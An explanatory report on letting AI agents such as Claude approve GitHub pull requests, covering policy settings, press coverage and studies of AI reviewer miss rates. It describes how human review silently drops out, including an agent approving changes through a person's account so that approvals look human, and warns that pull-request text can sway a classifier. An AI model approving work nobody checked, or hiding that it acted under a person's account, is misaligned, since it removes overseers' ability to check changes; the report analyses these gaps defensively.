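The best argument for a policy file is that it can describe what a team wants. Mawer observes that for most teams the whole review policy is a GitHub setting of one approval, which treats a spelling correction and a new payment system alike. To write the shop's three rules, Maya and her colleagues had to discuss which changes deserve more attention, and they know the code better than an administrator who looks after hundreds of repositories. The file also keeps a history, so anyone who asks next year why billing takes two people should find the answer in the `purpose`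 line and the pull request that added it.

An administrator's switch is easier to control than a policy file. A security manager can turn Copilot's approvals off for a whole enterprise, and no developer can turn them back on by merging a file. Checking many repositories is also quicker when each has the same few settings. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), administrators have been able to manage Copilot's review settings with scripts since November, from the enterprise down to a single repository. With policy files, a company with 200 repositories may end up with 200 different policies, some written by people who didn't know that the author fills a seat.

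In January 2022, well before AI could review code, GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops GitHub Actions, its automation service, from approving pull requests. Without it, a developer could use an automated job to supply the required approval and merge a change that no other user had reviewed. GitHub still allowed these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so organizations had to opt out. For Copilot, GitHub chose to block approvals by default.

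Companies can combine the two designs, because administrators can set a minimum in GitHub that applies whatever the policy file contains. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) describes how an administrator can require a certain number of approvals from a named team for particular files and folders, in one repository or across an enterprise. The shop's administrator could require two approvals from the payments team for `billing`, and one from a senior developer for `.claude` and `.github`. Claude isn't a member of either team, so its approval wouldn't count towards these requirements. The developers could then adjust the rest of the policy as they learn how well it works, but they couldn't remove the requirement that people check billing.

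## When a change can merge with no second person looking

Anthropic warns in its documentation for Claude Approvals that a pull request can merge when nobody but its author has looked at it. *Coding Agents*, Amplifying's index of what coding agents do in public on GitHub, counts a pull request as reviewed only if a person other than the author reviewed it. By that measure, 54.5% of 268 merged pull requests from agents had no human reviewer. The sample is small and some of those public projects may have only one active developer, so the figure is a poor guide to how often this happens at companies.

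A team may choose to work this way. It's more worrying when a team wrongly believes that a second person still looks at every change.

### How the second person drops out

GitHub's rule on approvals and the Claude Approvals check can each make a pull request wait for people. Under GitHub's rule, described in GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, authors can't approve their own pull requests, but Claude can supply the approval. Under the Claude Approvals check, the author can count as one of the required approvers. Maya, the developer at the online shop, can therefore satisfy both without a colleague if each requires only one approver. An administrator who looked at either setting alone would think it required a second person.

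If no administrator has made Claude Approvals a required check, Maya can merge a billing change that is still waiting for two people's approval, as long as she has met GitHub's own rules. Requiring the check and running the policy in enforce mode prevents this.

Even when a team requires an approving review, GitHub lets repository owners and administrators merge without one unless the team extends the rule to them. At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, administrators could do this for nearly ten weeks. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, counted 391 merges in that time, excluding automatic library updates, and 264 of them had no prior approval from anyone but the change's author.

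With `seats: 1`, the author fills the only seat. This is harmless while GitHub requires one approval and Claude only comments, because a colleague still has to approve the change. But if someone later edits the rule from `comments` to `approves`, Claude's approval meets GitHub's requirement, and the change can merge without a colleague looking at it. Excluding authors from the seat or requiring two seats prevents this.

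A rule with `seats: 0` goes further and lets a pull request written by a bot merge without any person looking at it. At Bashi AI, a bot that updates outside libraries accounted for 63 of 786 merged pull requests in about three months. That is roughly five a week, which one person can easily look at, though teams may be tempted to use `seats: 0` for such bots because they open many similar pull requests. Setting `seats: 1` should require a person to look, since a bot can't fill the seat.

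This protection depends on whose account opens the pull request. When a developer uses `/ship`, GitHub names the developer as the author even if Claude wrote everything, so the developer would presumably fill the required role.

Claude can also give the one approval required on GitHub. *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval* (roughly, "AI can approve PRs now, but don't rush to count it"; ryanvale, 2026) describes a repository with two engineers that requires one approval. Each engineer takes a green tick to mean that the other has looked. Once an AI approval counts, the same tick no longer means that. ryanvale was writing about GitHub's Copilot, but the point applies equally to Claude.

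Raising the number of approvals GitHub requires from one to two is a clumsy remedy. A help page at the shop would then need approval from both Claude and a colleague. Ordinary code, where Claude only comments, would need approval from two colleagues, which doubles the reviewing on most of the team's work. In its course on AI review, Anthropic recommends that teams require a code owner's approval instead, because GitHub can count a bot's review towards the required number. The shop could list people as code owners for `src` and `billing` and leave `docs` without an owner, so that Claude can still approve help pages.

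Claude can approve a change that has had no review, because a rule with `claude: approves` doesn't start Code Review. A team can prevent this by letting Claude approve only when Code Review passes, but the author may still be the only person who has seen the change.

### Approvals that don't show who looked

A colleague's approval may also be out of date. Suppose Tom approves Maya's free shipping change and PR Steward then pushes a repair. Unless the team has set GitHub to dismiss stale approvals, Tom's approval still counts, even though he hasn't seen the repair.

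Turning on that setting creates a little extra work, but it's worth it to have a person approve the final version. At Bashi AI, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests in less than three weeks. In 29 of those cases, the new commit had only brought the branch up to date with the main version, and one engineer told Manji that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort".

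An agent that acts through a person's account is harder to detect. From 3 October, Bashi AI's GitHub rules required an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges into the main version up to 16 October, again excluding library updates, had one. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval came from a Claude Code session using the account of Manji, the company's technical lead. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs that an agent had worked on it.

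Manji could establish this because Claude Code keeps transcripts of its sessions. GitHub showed ordinary approvals by the technical lead. In some of them the agent relayed a decision Manji had made, and in others the agent made the decision itself, but there is no record of which were which. So the number of changes that no second person judged may be lower than 71. The other 192 may not all have had a careful human reader either, because one of the two engineers used agents to read changes and draft reviews, then checked the agents' findings.

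This is one small company that uses agents unusually heavily, but the same thing could happen wherever developers let an agent use their login. Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent, points out in its *Repo safety* documentation that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account from that person. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, requiring approval from someone listed in a code-owners file that names only people, and letting only people change the protection rules.

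| How the second person drops out | What to look for | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub doesn't require the Claude Approvals check | A pull request merged while the check was still waiting for people | Make the check required, use enforce mode and include administrators |
| The author fills the only seat | `seats: 1` in the policy and no other person on the pull request | Exclude authors from the seat, or ask for two |
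| The policy has no seats and a bot is the author | A merged bot change with no person on it | Ask for at least one seat |
| Claude supplies GitHub's one approval | `claude[bot]` is the only approving reviewer | Require a code owner and list only people |
| Claude approves without a review | An approval from Claude but no completed Code Review | Let Claude approve only when Code Review passes |
| Someone pushes commits after a colleague approves | The last commit is newer than the last approval | Dismiss stale approvals |
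| An agent approves through a person's account | Often nothing on GitHub, so check the agent's transcripts | Give agents separate accounts and keep approval rights for people |

### How a policy file can stop automatic reviews

Adding an approval policy can also reduce how much Claude reviews, because automatic Code Review usually stops running on pull requests that the policy fully covers, unless a rule requires it. ryanvale stresses that this happens in both observe and enforce modes.

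A team that already runs Code Review on every push might cautiously add a policy in observe mode, expecting only to see what Claude would decide. But if the policy covers the whole repository and has no `advisory` line, most automatic reviews stop on the day it merges. Colleagues still have to approve changes, but they no longer have Claude's findings to help them. They may not notice, because a pull request without comments from Claude looks like one in which Claude found nothing.

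A policy that covers only some folders may remove automatic review from some changes but not others. A change to `docs` alone might lose its review, while a change to both `docs` and a folder that no rule covers would keep it. Someone who tests the policy with one mixed pull request could wrongly conclude that reviews still run everywhere.

The effect is worse when a rule also lets Claude approve. Before the policy, every help page at the shop got an automatic review and a colleague's approval. If the rule sets `claude: approves`, has one seat and omits Code Review, a help page can merge without either.

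Anthropic's example policy includes the `advisory` line, so a team that copies the whole example should keep its automatic reviews. But the line doesn't make Claude's approval wait for a good result.

ryanvale proposes a short trial, though without having run it. The team writes down its Code Review settings and GitHub requirements before it adds the policy, then opens an ordinary change and a change to the policy itself. For each, it records which review it expected and which review ran. ryanvale also suggests including a change that spans several folders. An even simpler test is to compare the number of automatic reviews in the week before the policy merged with the number in the week after.

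### Mawer's objection to the starter policy

A team that knows about all of these cases can still lose its second reader by copying the wrong example policy. On 27 November, four days after the launch, Mawer criticized the first starter policy in Anthropic's setup instructions. Under that policy, once Code Review passes, a change needs only one person, who can be its author, and Claude may approve it.

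If Maya's free shipping change passes Code Review, she fills the only seat herself, Claude gives the approval that GitHub counts, and the change can merge without a second person looking at it. The starter policy keeps Claude from approving code that nothing has reviewed, but it lets almost every kind of change merge this way.

Anthropic also publishes a much stricter example on its overview page for Approvals. That policy requires two people on every change, doesn't let Claude approve anything and starts in observe mode. Mawer's complaint is about one of Anthropic's examples, but it still matters because people in a hurry often copy the first example they find.

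Mawer's other complaint is about the short list of files that always need a person, whatever the policy's other rules permit. Besides the policy, the classifiers, `CODEOWNERS` and the top folder's `REVIEW.md`, the list covers only `.gitattributes` (how Git handles particular files), `.gitmodules` and submodule pointers (which outside repositories the project includes, and at which version), and symlinks (files that point to other files).

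Apart from the `.github` folder, Mawer names three important files that are missing. `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md` contain instructions that coding agents read before they start work, and `.mcp.json` lists outside tools and data that Claude Code can connect to.

A bad edit to one of the instruction files could affect many later changes. If someone adds a line to `CLAUDE.md` saying that prices may round down, Claude may follow it each time it works on the shop's checkout. Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, found that the number of public `AGENTS.md` files on GitHub grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026. Sharma also notes that nothing forces agents to obey these files, which limits the harm a bad line can do but makes it harder to predict.

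Mawer applied the starter policy to a real repository to see how much this matters in practice. If Code Review passed, almost every change that edited agent instructions, a dependency (an outside library the program uses) or a CI workflow could merge with nobody but its author looking at it. This doesn't mean that those changes were faulty or that they would all have passed Code Review. Someone who had read the policy would expect roughly this result, because the policy gives such files no special protection.

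A team can close the gap by adding a rule that doesn't use a classifier and requires someone other than the author to approve changes to these files and to dependency lists. The shop would then need a colleague to approve an edit to `CLAUDE.md` even if Claude found nothing wrong with it.

### What Mawer's rule would cost

Mawer accepts AI approval on narrow, low-risk paths under rules that use facts about the change. The limit is that classifiers may add reviewers but never remove them, because text in a pull request can influence a classifier's answer.

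Mawer's rule requires a modest amount of reviewing time from a small team. If the team merges 20 changes a day and four of them touch only help pages, Claude can approve those four, because the folder alone determines that they qualify. At ten minutes each, the other 16 take a colleague about two hours and 40 minutes a day, which is the most time the starter policy could save.

Human review would take more time at Vercel, which hosts websites and builds tools for web developers. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe a repository with more than 400 pull requests a week, where an agent reviews and merges 58% of them. Sending all of those back to people would take about 39 hours a week at ten minutes each, roughly one engineer's full working week. Mawer's rule would require somewhat less time if simple facts, such as which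 folder a change is in, could identify some of them as safe.

The time a pull request spends waiting for a reviewer probably matters more than the time the reviewer spends reading it. Before Vercel changed its review process, a pull request took an average of 29 hours to go from ready for review to merged, and it now takes 10.9. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that Customer.io, which makes software for sending marketing messages, cut its merge time from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Mawer's rule would give up some of this gain, though a team can also shorten the wait by having colleagues start reviews sooner.

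Many of the human reviews that Vercel gave up were thin. People had approved over half of the pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Phamous and colleagues reasonably ask what such reviews protect against. But a review without comments can still be useful, because the code may have been fine and the reviewer may have learned how it works.

The safety record of AI approval is encouraging but short. Bates reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved pull requests. If every change carried the same independent risk, zero incidents in 500 would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. At Vercel's volume, that rate would mean more than one incident a week. The true rate may be far lower, but 500 changes are too few to show that, and they are even weaker evidence about code riskier than what they contained.

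Mawer's rule also has a logical weakness, because a team could obey it by rewording its policy without making anything safer. A policy could require two people and drop to one if Code Review passes, or require one person and add a second if Code Review doesn't pass. The first version removes a reviewer and the second adds one, but both require the same people in the same circumstances.

A better test starts with the fewest people, including the author, who could end up looking at a change under any answer the classifier gives. The team should ask whether it would accept that number if the classifier were wrong. For the shop's test fixtures, which customers never use, the author alone is probably enough, so letting Code Review's result decide whether a second person looks is a reasonable exception to Mawer's wording. For checkout code, the author alone isn't enough, so the policy should require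 a colleague to look whatever Code Review finds.

Several companies have looser rules than this. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of pull requests merge on automatic approval with no human reviewer. North's *Review is the bottleneck now* says that at Rewind, which backs up companies' data, AI is the only reviewer for a limited set of low-risk changes. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes a policy that combines a fixed limit of 1,000 changed lines with a model's judgment on matters such as whether a change affects passwords and keys. That limit is generous, so much of the protection depends on the model noticing what a change affects. The shop could use the same policy more safely by adding a rule that a colleague must always review changes to its billing and login folders.

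Stark explains how Ona, which makes software for running coding agents, decided which changes count as low-risk. For two weeks the company tracked pull requests on which the human reviewer added nothing beyond an approval. These were mostly small, passed their tests and didn't touch sensitive areas or infrastructure. Ona then wrote a policy for such changes, under which engineers can't classify their own work as low-risk.

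The shop could do the same exercise with little effort, but two weeks would cover only about 200 pull requests, so a fault that occurs once in a thousand changes probably wouldn't appear. Before letting Claude approve changes to a folder, the team should also consider the worst mistake possible there and how quickly the shop could undo it. A wrong opening time on a help page takes a few minutes to correct, but a wrong delivery promise may oblige the shop to honor orders customers have already placed.

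## What Decrypt, Tom's Guide and ITPro reported

Most of the press covered Claude Ship on 24 November, the day after the launch. Decrypt, Tom's Guide and ITPro all reported that Claude could now approve code. Their accounts differed on how much control teams have, and only ITPro put Anthropic's warning about missed faults in its headline.

### Three articles from the day after the launch

Jose Antonio Lanz's article for Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, led with AI approving its own code and said that teams decide when a human checks it. This is a fair summary, because Claude can't approve anything until a team has a policy that allows it. But it slightly overstates the teams' control, since they can also lose their second reader through a combination of settings that nobody chose on purpose.

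The headline in Tom's Guide, a consumer technology site, has no such condition. In *Claude can now write, review and approve its own code*, Caswell (2026) promises to explain why this is "a big deal". Claude already wrote and reviewed code, so only the approving is new for Claude. GitHub's Copilot had been able to approve changes since September.

The article's preview text calls Claude Ship "a major upgrade" that is worth exploring even for people "just starting out" with vibe coding, which means building software by telling an AI what to do, often without reading the code. This is poor advice for most beginners. Claude Approvals is only available on Team and Enterprise plans, and someone who works alone has no colleague whose approval Claude could replace. A beginner at a company with one of these plans could use it, but would probably struggle to notice a bad repair.

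ITPro is written for people who manage technology at companies. The headline of its article, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* (Kobie, 2026), also says the company warns that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The headline mentions fixing and reviewing code, but not approving it. The line underneath describes tools that let agents "automatically approve changes" and doesn't mention the team's policy.

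Someone who reads only that headline learns that Claude may overlook faults, but not why this matters more than it did in March. Code Review only posted comments then, so a colleague still had to approve the change and might notice what Claude had missed. If Claude can also approve the change, there may be no colleague checking it.

### Where the warning comes from

Kobie quotes the warning accurately. Anthropic's launch post puts it in the text attached to the first illustration, after a sentence about what the product does. ITPro gave it much more prominence, which seems reasonable for readers who might buy the product.

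The warning's wording is closer to the general notice that companies attach to most AI products than to a disclosure of a particular weakness in Claude Ship, though "the company warns" could suggest that Anthropic had found one. The chat assistant on Anthropic's documentation site has a very similar notice that its responses "are generated using AI and may contain mistakes".

*Claude能自己批代码了！8个月前还说那是人的事* (2026) (roughly, "Claude can now approve code itself! Eight months ago that was a job for people"), from the Chinese technology publication 新智元, repeats the notice and describes which faults Claude is likely to miss. According to the article, experienced programmers find that AI is good at finding bugs it can trace through the code, but more often misses problems between services in large, old systems, where only people who have run into a pitfall know about it.

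Its example of a traceable bug, which comes from Anthropic, involves `Retry-After`, a field that a busy server uses to specify when a program should retry. The field may contain a number of seconds or a date, but the code always treated it as a number. If the server sent a date, the waiting time would become zero, and the program would retry continuously until it overwhelmed the server. Code Review could identify the bug from the code and the published web standard.

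Suppose the online shop's warehouse ignores any order edited after 6 p.m., and nobody wrote this down. If Maya adds a button that lets customers change their orders in the evening, Claude can't learn from the code that those changes will be lost, but a colleague who dealt with the last batch of missing parcels might remember.

新智元 doesn't name the programmers or give any figures, so this is weak evidence. But it is more useful to a buyer than the notice, because it suggests which changes a person should still read.

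### What the notice tells a buyer

The notice would also apply to a human reviewer, since people miss bugs and security vulnerabilities too. To compare Claude with a person, a buyer would need to know how often each misses them.

Suppose the shop merges 420 pull requests a month and 21 of them (5%) contain a fault that customers would notice. Claude would let through about two of these a month if it missed one in ten, and ten or eleven if it missed half. The shop might accept the first rate and would probably reject the second, but the notice would be true in either case. Measured miss rates exist for some AI reviewers, but the notice doesn't cite any.

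It also doesn't distinguish minor faults, such as a misspelled button label, from serious ones, such as a flaw in the login page that could expose customers' accounts. Both count as issues that Claude may miss.

The verb "miss" is also too narrow. It suits a reviewer, but Claude Ship also edits and approves code. PR Steward could introduce a fault while repairing something else. Claude Approvals could approve a help page with a false delivery promise under a rule that doesn't require a review. Claude wouldn't have missed that error in the ordinary sense, because it never looked for it.

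The notice also doesn't cover who pays for a mistake. If a wrong price goes live and the shop has to honor 300 orders at a loss, its contract with Anthropic determines whether it can recover any of the money. Before turning on approvals, a manager should ask a lawyer whether the contract limits claims for lost revenue and whether it treats beta features differently, since PR Steward and Claude Approvals are both in beta. The manager should also check the shop's insurance policy and its agreements with large customers, because either might require a person to approve changes.

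新智元 ends by telling developers that they will now answer for every approval their policy allows Claude to give, as well as for bugs in the lines they wrote. That seems right, and it is a good reason for a team to record who wrote each rule in the policy.

The warnings in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Approvals are more useful than the one in ITPro's headline. The documentation lists ways a pull request can merge without a second reader, and the settings to check for each. A manager with time for only one page about the product should read that one.

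### Whether Claude approves its own code

Lanz and Caswell report that Claude can approve code it wrote if the team's policy allows it. The rules mostly depend on which files a change affects, though the phrase "its own code" may suggest a special permission that a team could grant or refuse. If the shop lets Claude approve changes to help pages, Claude can approve a new paragraph whether Maya or Claude wrote it.

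A policy can depend on who opened a pull request, so a team could treat bot accounts differently. But GitHub lists Maya as the author of anything she hands over with `/ship`, so a team that wants Claude to approve only code written by people would find that rule hard to enforce.

新智元's headline contrasts the launch with Anthropic's March announcement of Code Review, in which the company said the agent wouldn't approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". The contrast is fair, but the statement was about Code Review, which still doesn't approve anything, and Anthropic gave that power to a separate agent. Anthropic also hadn't promised that approval would always be a human decision, and its use of "still" suggested that this could change.

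Anthropic changed its position on approval in a little over eight months, so a buyer shouldn't rely on current descriptions of what its agents won't do. If the shop wants a person to approve every billing change, it should require that in GitHub's own rules, which will still apply if Anthropic gives PR Steward more power next year.

### Whether people are still involved

None of the three articles claims outright that Claude Ship works without people, but the phrase "hands the reins to agents" comes close. The team's settings determine whether a second person looks at a change.

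Anthropic lets Claude approve some of the company's code changes, but not all. According to 新智元, the company sorts changes into three levels of risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation and internal features that aren't yet open to outside users, can go through without human review. Medium-risk changes need one person to sign off, and a small group of the most dangerous ones needs two. Changes to billing, login or CI need at least one person to sign off, whatever their risk level.

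People can also be involved without reviewing the code. Claude did most of the work on the documentation fix that Anthropic uses as its example, but Pogorelec explains that the fix began with a customer who had misunderstood a page about usage data. A product manager asked Claude Tag, another Anthropic agent, whether anyone was already fixing it, and the agent opened the pull request.

Agents can also need someone to stop them. 新智元 retells a case from Anthropic in which one AI wrote a pull request, another reviewed it, and the two went through more than 50 rounds of changes in a night before the author stopped the exchange by hand.

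### Whether Claude ships code by itself

Hale's TechRadar headline describes Claude Ship as shipping code fixes "all on its own". If "ship" means releasing fixes to users, which is a separate step from approving them, this is the least accurate headline of the group. More charitably, Hale could mean that PR Steward pushes repairs to a pull request without asking first, which it does when a team sets it to run automatically. But those repairs go to the author's branch, where customers can't see them, and few readers would understand the headline that way.

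*Anthropic's Claude Ship automates the final stage of the software development pipeline* (Wheatley, 2026) blurs the same distinction. After approval, a software pipeline usually continues with a merge, a release and a period of watching for problems. A manager who believed the headline might think Claude handles these steps too, and not ask who would notice a fault after the release.

Coverage has also erred in the opposite direction. Reuters' *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to help developers ship code faster* (2026) is a short, accurate list of facts. One item says PR Steward is designed "not to approve or merge code changes on its own", and the next says Claude Approvals can approve routine changes if team rules allow. The Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle published the Reuters report with the sentence about PR Steward as its subheading. Under a headline about Claude Ship, that sentence's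 phrase "the tool" seems to mean the entire product, so a hurried reader would conclude that Claude can't approve code at all.

This mistake could do more harm than Hale's. A manager who fears that Claude will release code by itself will probably check the settings before turning anything on, but one who thinks it can't approve anything has less reason to.

The distinction between approving and merging also has an exception outside Claude Ship. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes a Claude Code desktop feature that can fix and merge pull requests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic updates Claude Code with desktop features*, Claude watches pull requests in the background, repairs CI errors and can merge a change once its tests pass.

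A developer could therefore have Claude write a help page, let Claude Approvals give the one approval that GitHub requires, and let the desktop app merge it. If the shop also releases every merge automatically, the page would reach customers without anyone having read it. A team checking what Claude can do should include the tools on developers' own computers.

### Which account helps a reader decide

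Several outlets began with the problem that Claude Ship is supposed to solve. Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, for DevOps.com, that developers can now produce code much faster than their teams can review it, so pull requests pile up waiting for review. A manager can check for this problem by measuring how long pull requests wait for a reviewer. A team with a two-hour wait may not have it, but if the wait is two days, the manager should find out whether reviewers are overloaded or just slow to start.

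This approach is weak because it makes faster approval sound like the whole solution. Smith says Anthropic wants to "move" the constraint, and the word is apt because quicker approvals may shift the delay to CI or to the people who deal with faults after a release.

Accounts of the backlog can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Anthropic reports that its Claude Code team merged over twice as many pull requests in September as in June, and that the proportion it had to revert dropped by over 40%. Pogorelec repeats Anthropic's caveat that Claude's review was only one part of a broader process. 新智元 adds that the share of pull requests receiving useful review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and suggests that reverts fell because problems were found before the merge. But Anthropic published the 54% figure in March, for the whole company, so it can't be a result from the same team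 over the same summer. All of these figures predate Claude Ship's launch.

TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026) is more practical. According to its summary, the agents work "under team policies," and the article covers what they cost and who can use them. For many readers, these details are the right place to start. For example, a hospital whose Claude account has the HIPAA configuration can't use Claude Approvals, regardless of its views on AI approval.

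Pogorelec's account in Help Net Security is the most useful for eligible teams. Its headline, *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, identifies the main change, that Claude can now be both the author and the approver. The "seat" is figurative, since only people can fill the seats in an approval policy. The opening paragraph adds that teams decide where Claude Ship runs and which changes require human approval. Even someone who stops reading there will know what to worry about and that the team's own rules can address it.

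Lanz gives Decrypt's readers much the same two facts. Caswell's headline includes only the first, and Kobie's includes neither, though its warning is a good reason to look for them. A manager who has read any of these articles could mark which of the shop's last 50 merged pull requests only the author needs to read. If there are hardly any, Claude's approvals would save the shop little time.

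## How well AI review catches faults

Anthropic's main evidence for handing code review to AI is still the Claude Code team's record from June to September 2026. According to Wang, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled in that period, and the share reverted fell by more than 40%. These are good results, but they don't measure how many faulty changes Claude would let through, which a manager needs to know when deciding on approvals.

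### What the fall in reverts shows

The number of reverts can rise even as the share of merged pull requests that are reverted falls. A team that reverts 5% of 100 pull requests in June and 3% of 200 in September goes from five reverts to six. When the number of merges doubles, the share has to halve to keep the number of reverts steady. Anthropic doesn't give exact figures, so the Claude Code team may have had more or fewer reverts in September than in June.

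Claude's review was also only one of the team's checks. The team has CI, a security review and a staged release, and before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change. An improvement in any of these checks, a better model writing the code, or smaller pull requests could have lowered the share of reverts. The published figures have no comparison group, such as a similar team that kept human review over the same months, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much Claude's review contributed.

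Some of the team's practices would reduce reverts even if the code were no better. The team can switch off a faulty new feature if it is behind a flag, or "fix forward" by merging a correction on top of the faulty change. Neither counts as a revert, although in both cases a fault got past the reviewers. Faults that nobody has noticed don't count either.

Timing may also make the September figure look better than it is. Wang's post appeared on 15 October, when the June changes had been in use for at least three and a half months and the latest September ones for about two weeks. If the team counts each revert in the month of the original merge, some reverts of September changes hadn't happened yet.

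Wang's team uses reverts and incidents as a guardrail, because a rise in either would mean the team had only moved human work from reviewing to repairing. This is sensible, since a rising share of reverts is a good reason to stop and investigate. However, a falling share is weak evidence that review has improved.

### What Anthropic's other figures measure

The rise from 16% to 54% in the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments is hard to interpret. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* took the 16% to mean comments by human reviewers. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't specify in its March post who wrote them. Either way, the figure counts pull requests that received comments, and a pull request can receive good comments and still contain a fault that reviewers missed.

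According to the same post, Code Review found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Anthropic says engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true share of wrong findings is probably higher, since an engineer who disagrees with a comment can ignore it instead of marking it. The figure also doesn't count the bugs Code Review missed, so an agent that reported only the most obvious bug in each pull request would do very well on this measure.

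Anthropic's examples show that Code Review can find serious faults that people overlook. In one example, a single-line change that looked routine would have broken authentication for a live service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. But a company could pick a few impressive catches from thousands of reviews, so these examples don't show how often Code Review finds such faults.

Clinton gives the closest figure to a detection rate that Anthropic has published. The company's current automated processes would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. These bugs were probably harder to find than average, because they had already got past the checks Anthropic had at the time. On the other hand, it's easier to judge a bug catchable once everyone knows what it did. The automated processes also include conventional scanning tools, so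 Claude may not account for the whole third.

### What Intercom measured

Clinton also cites Intercom, one of the companies that let AI approve some changes. Its deployments doubled while downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35%. These figures alone don't show that AI approval made Intercom's software more reliable.

Intercom says those two results come from a nine-month effort to double the productivity of its whole research and development organization, of which AI approval was one part. Four out of five pull requests still don't get automatic approval. Intercom also points out that most of its largest outages had nothing to do with changes to product code.

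There is less evidence on approval itself. Intercom ran a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and reverted none of the ones its agent approved. But it reverts only 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the software that runs on its servers). At that rate, a batch of 100 changes would more often than not have no reverts, so the pilot is weak evidence of how good the approver was.

Intercom compares that 0.53% with the 5.39% of human-written backend changes it reverts. This compares changes by who wrote them, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who approved them. Agents now drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, and the few that people write may well include more of the urgent or awkward work they prefer to do themselves. The approving agent also refuses large pull requests, which leaves the riskier changes to human reviewers. This is good practice, but it means that AI-approved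 changes should have fewer reverts even if the agent is no better than a person at spotting faults.

### Independent studies of reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) stud​ied 196,212 pull requests at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a person also fell, from about 39% to 21%.

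The share of reverts fell slightly over this period. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature. These results are reassuring, and the company's employees took no part in the analysis.

The company also provides a real example of the arithmetic above. At the level of AI use it had reached by April 2026, each developer opened an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share of reverts fell by roughly a fifth even though their number rose. The researchers read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many defects and incidents don't lead to reverts. People still reviewed about two thirds of the pull requests, so the study can't show what happens when AI is the only reviewer.

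In public projects, the revert rate for AI-written code depends on which agent wrote it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that 11.5% of those written by people were reverted, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Cognition's Devin. Claude Code's rate was 10.5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the human rate but based on only 267 pull requests. All the code dates from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe agents that newer models have since replaced.

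Kraishan and Intercom define reverts differently, so Kraishan's much higher percentages are not directly comparable with Intercom's. Kraishan counted any revert within 90 days that touched the file the pull request had changed most, which can include reverts of somebody else's work. A manager comparing a team's revert share with a published one should check the definition first.

Researchers have tried to get around the limits of counting reverts. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) counts follow-up fixes to agents' merged pull requests, which would include faults that someone fixed with a later change instead of a revert. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) covers 248,641 AI-written pull requests that an AI also reviewed, and measures how quickly the reviews came and what kinds of comment they contained. It can't show how often the reviewers were right,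 because nobody knows how many faults the pull requests contained.

### Tests with known faults

To measure a miss rate, researchers need changes with known faults. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with 174 bugs that open-source Python projects had fixed. For each bug, they traced the pull request that introduced it, gave that pull request to an AI reviewer and checked whether any of the reviewer's comments identified the bug.

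The best reviewers found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, found 8.1%, even though 78% of its comments were useful in some way. A team that tried it for a week would see mostly sensible comments and could easily conclude that it caught most bugs.

The two strongest models did better on high-severity bugs, finding 46% and 49% of them. They were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models have overtaken both, so a third is a poor estimate of the share of bugs the best current reviewers can find. The results still show that a reviewer can miss most bugs even when a high share of its comments are useful.

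In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (March 2026), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tested four review tools on 234 problems that human reviewers had raised in 184 pull requests. They turned each problem into an automatic test. A coding agent then revised the pull request using only the AI tool's comments, and the tool got credit if the revised code passed the test. Claude Code scored highest at 32.1%, followed by Devin at 24.8%, the open-source PR-Agent at 23.1% and Codex at 20.1%. At least one of the four tools got credit for 41.5% of the problems.

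Some of these misses were disagreements about the fix. In one pull request, a database field was limited to 200 characters. Claude noticed the limit and suggested raising or documenting it, but the human reviewer wanted a field without one, so Claude got no credit. The tools also raised valid points that the people had missed. The researchers checked 92 AI comments by hand and found 84% useful. The other 16% give a rough idea of how many comments are noise. Claude Code averaged 7.3 comments per pull request.

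Neither test shows whether people or AI are better reviewers. Zhang and colleagues score human reviewers at 100%, but only because the test consists of problems that people found. In the test by Pereira and colleagues, every bug had reached the main version of the code, so any human reviewers had missed all of them. A fair comparison would need people and AI to review the same changes, with faults that neither had helped to select.

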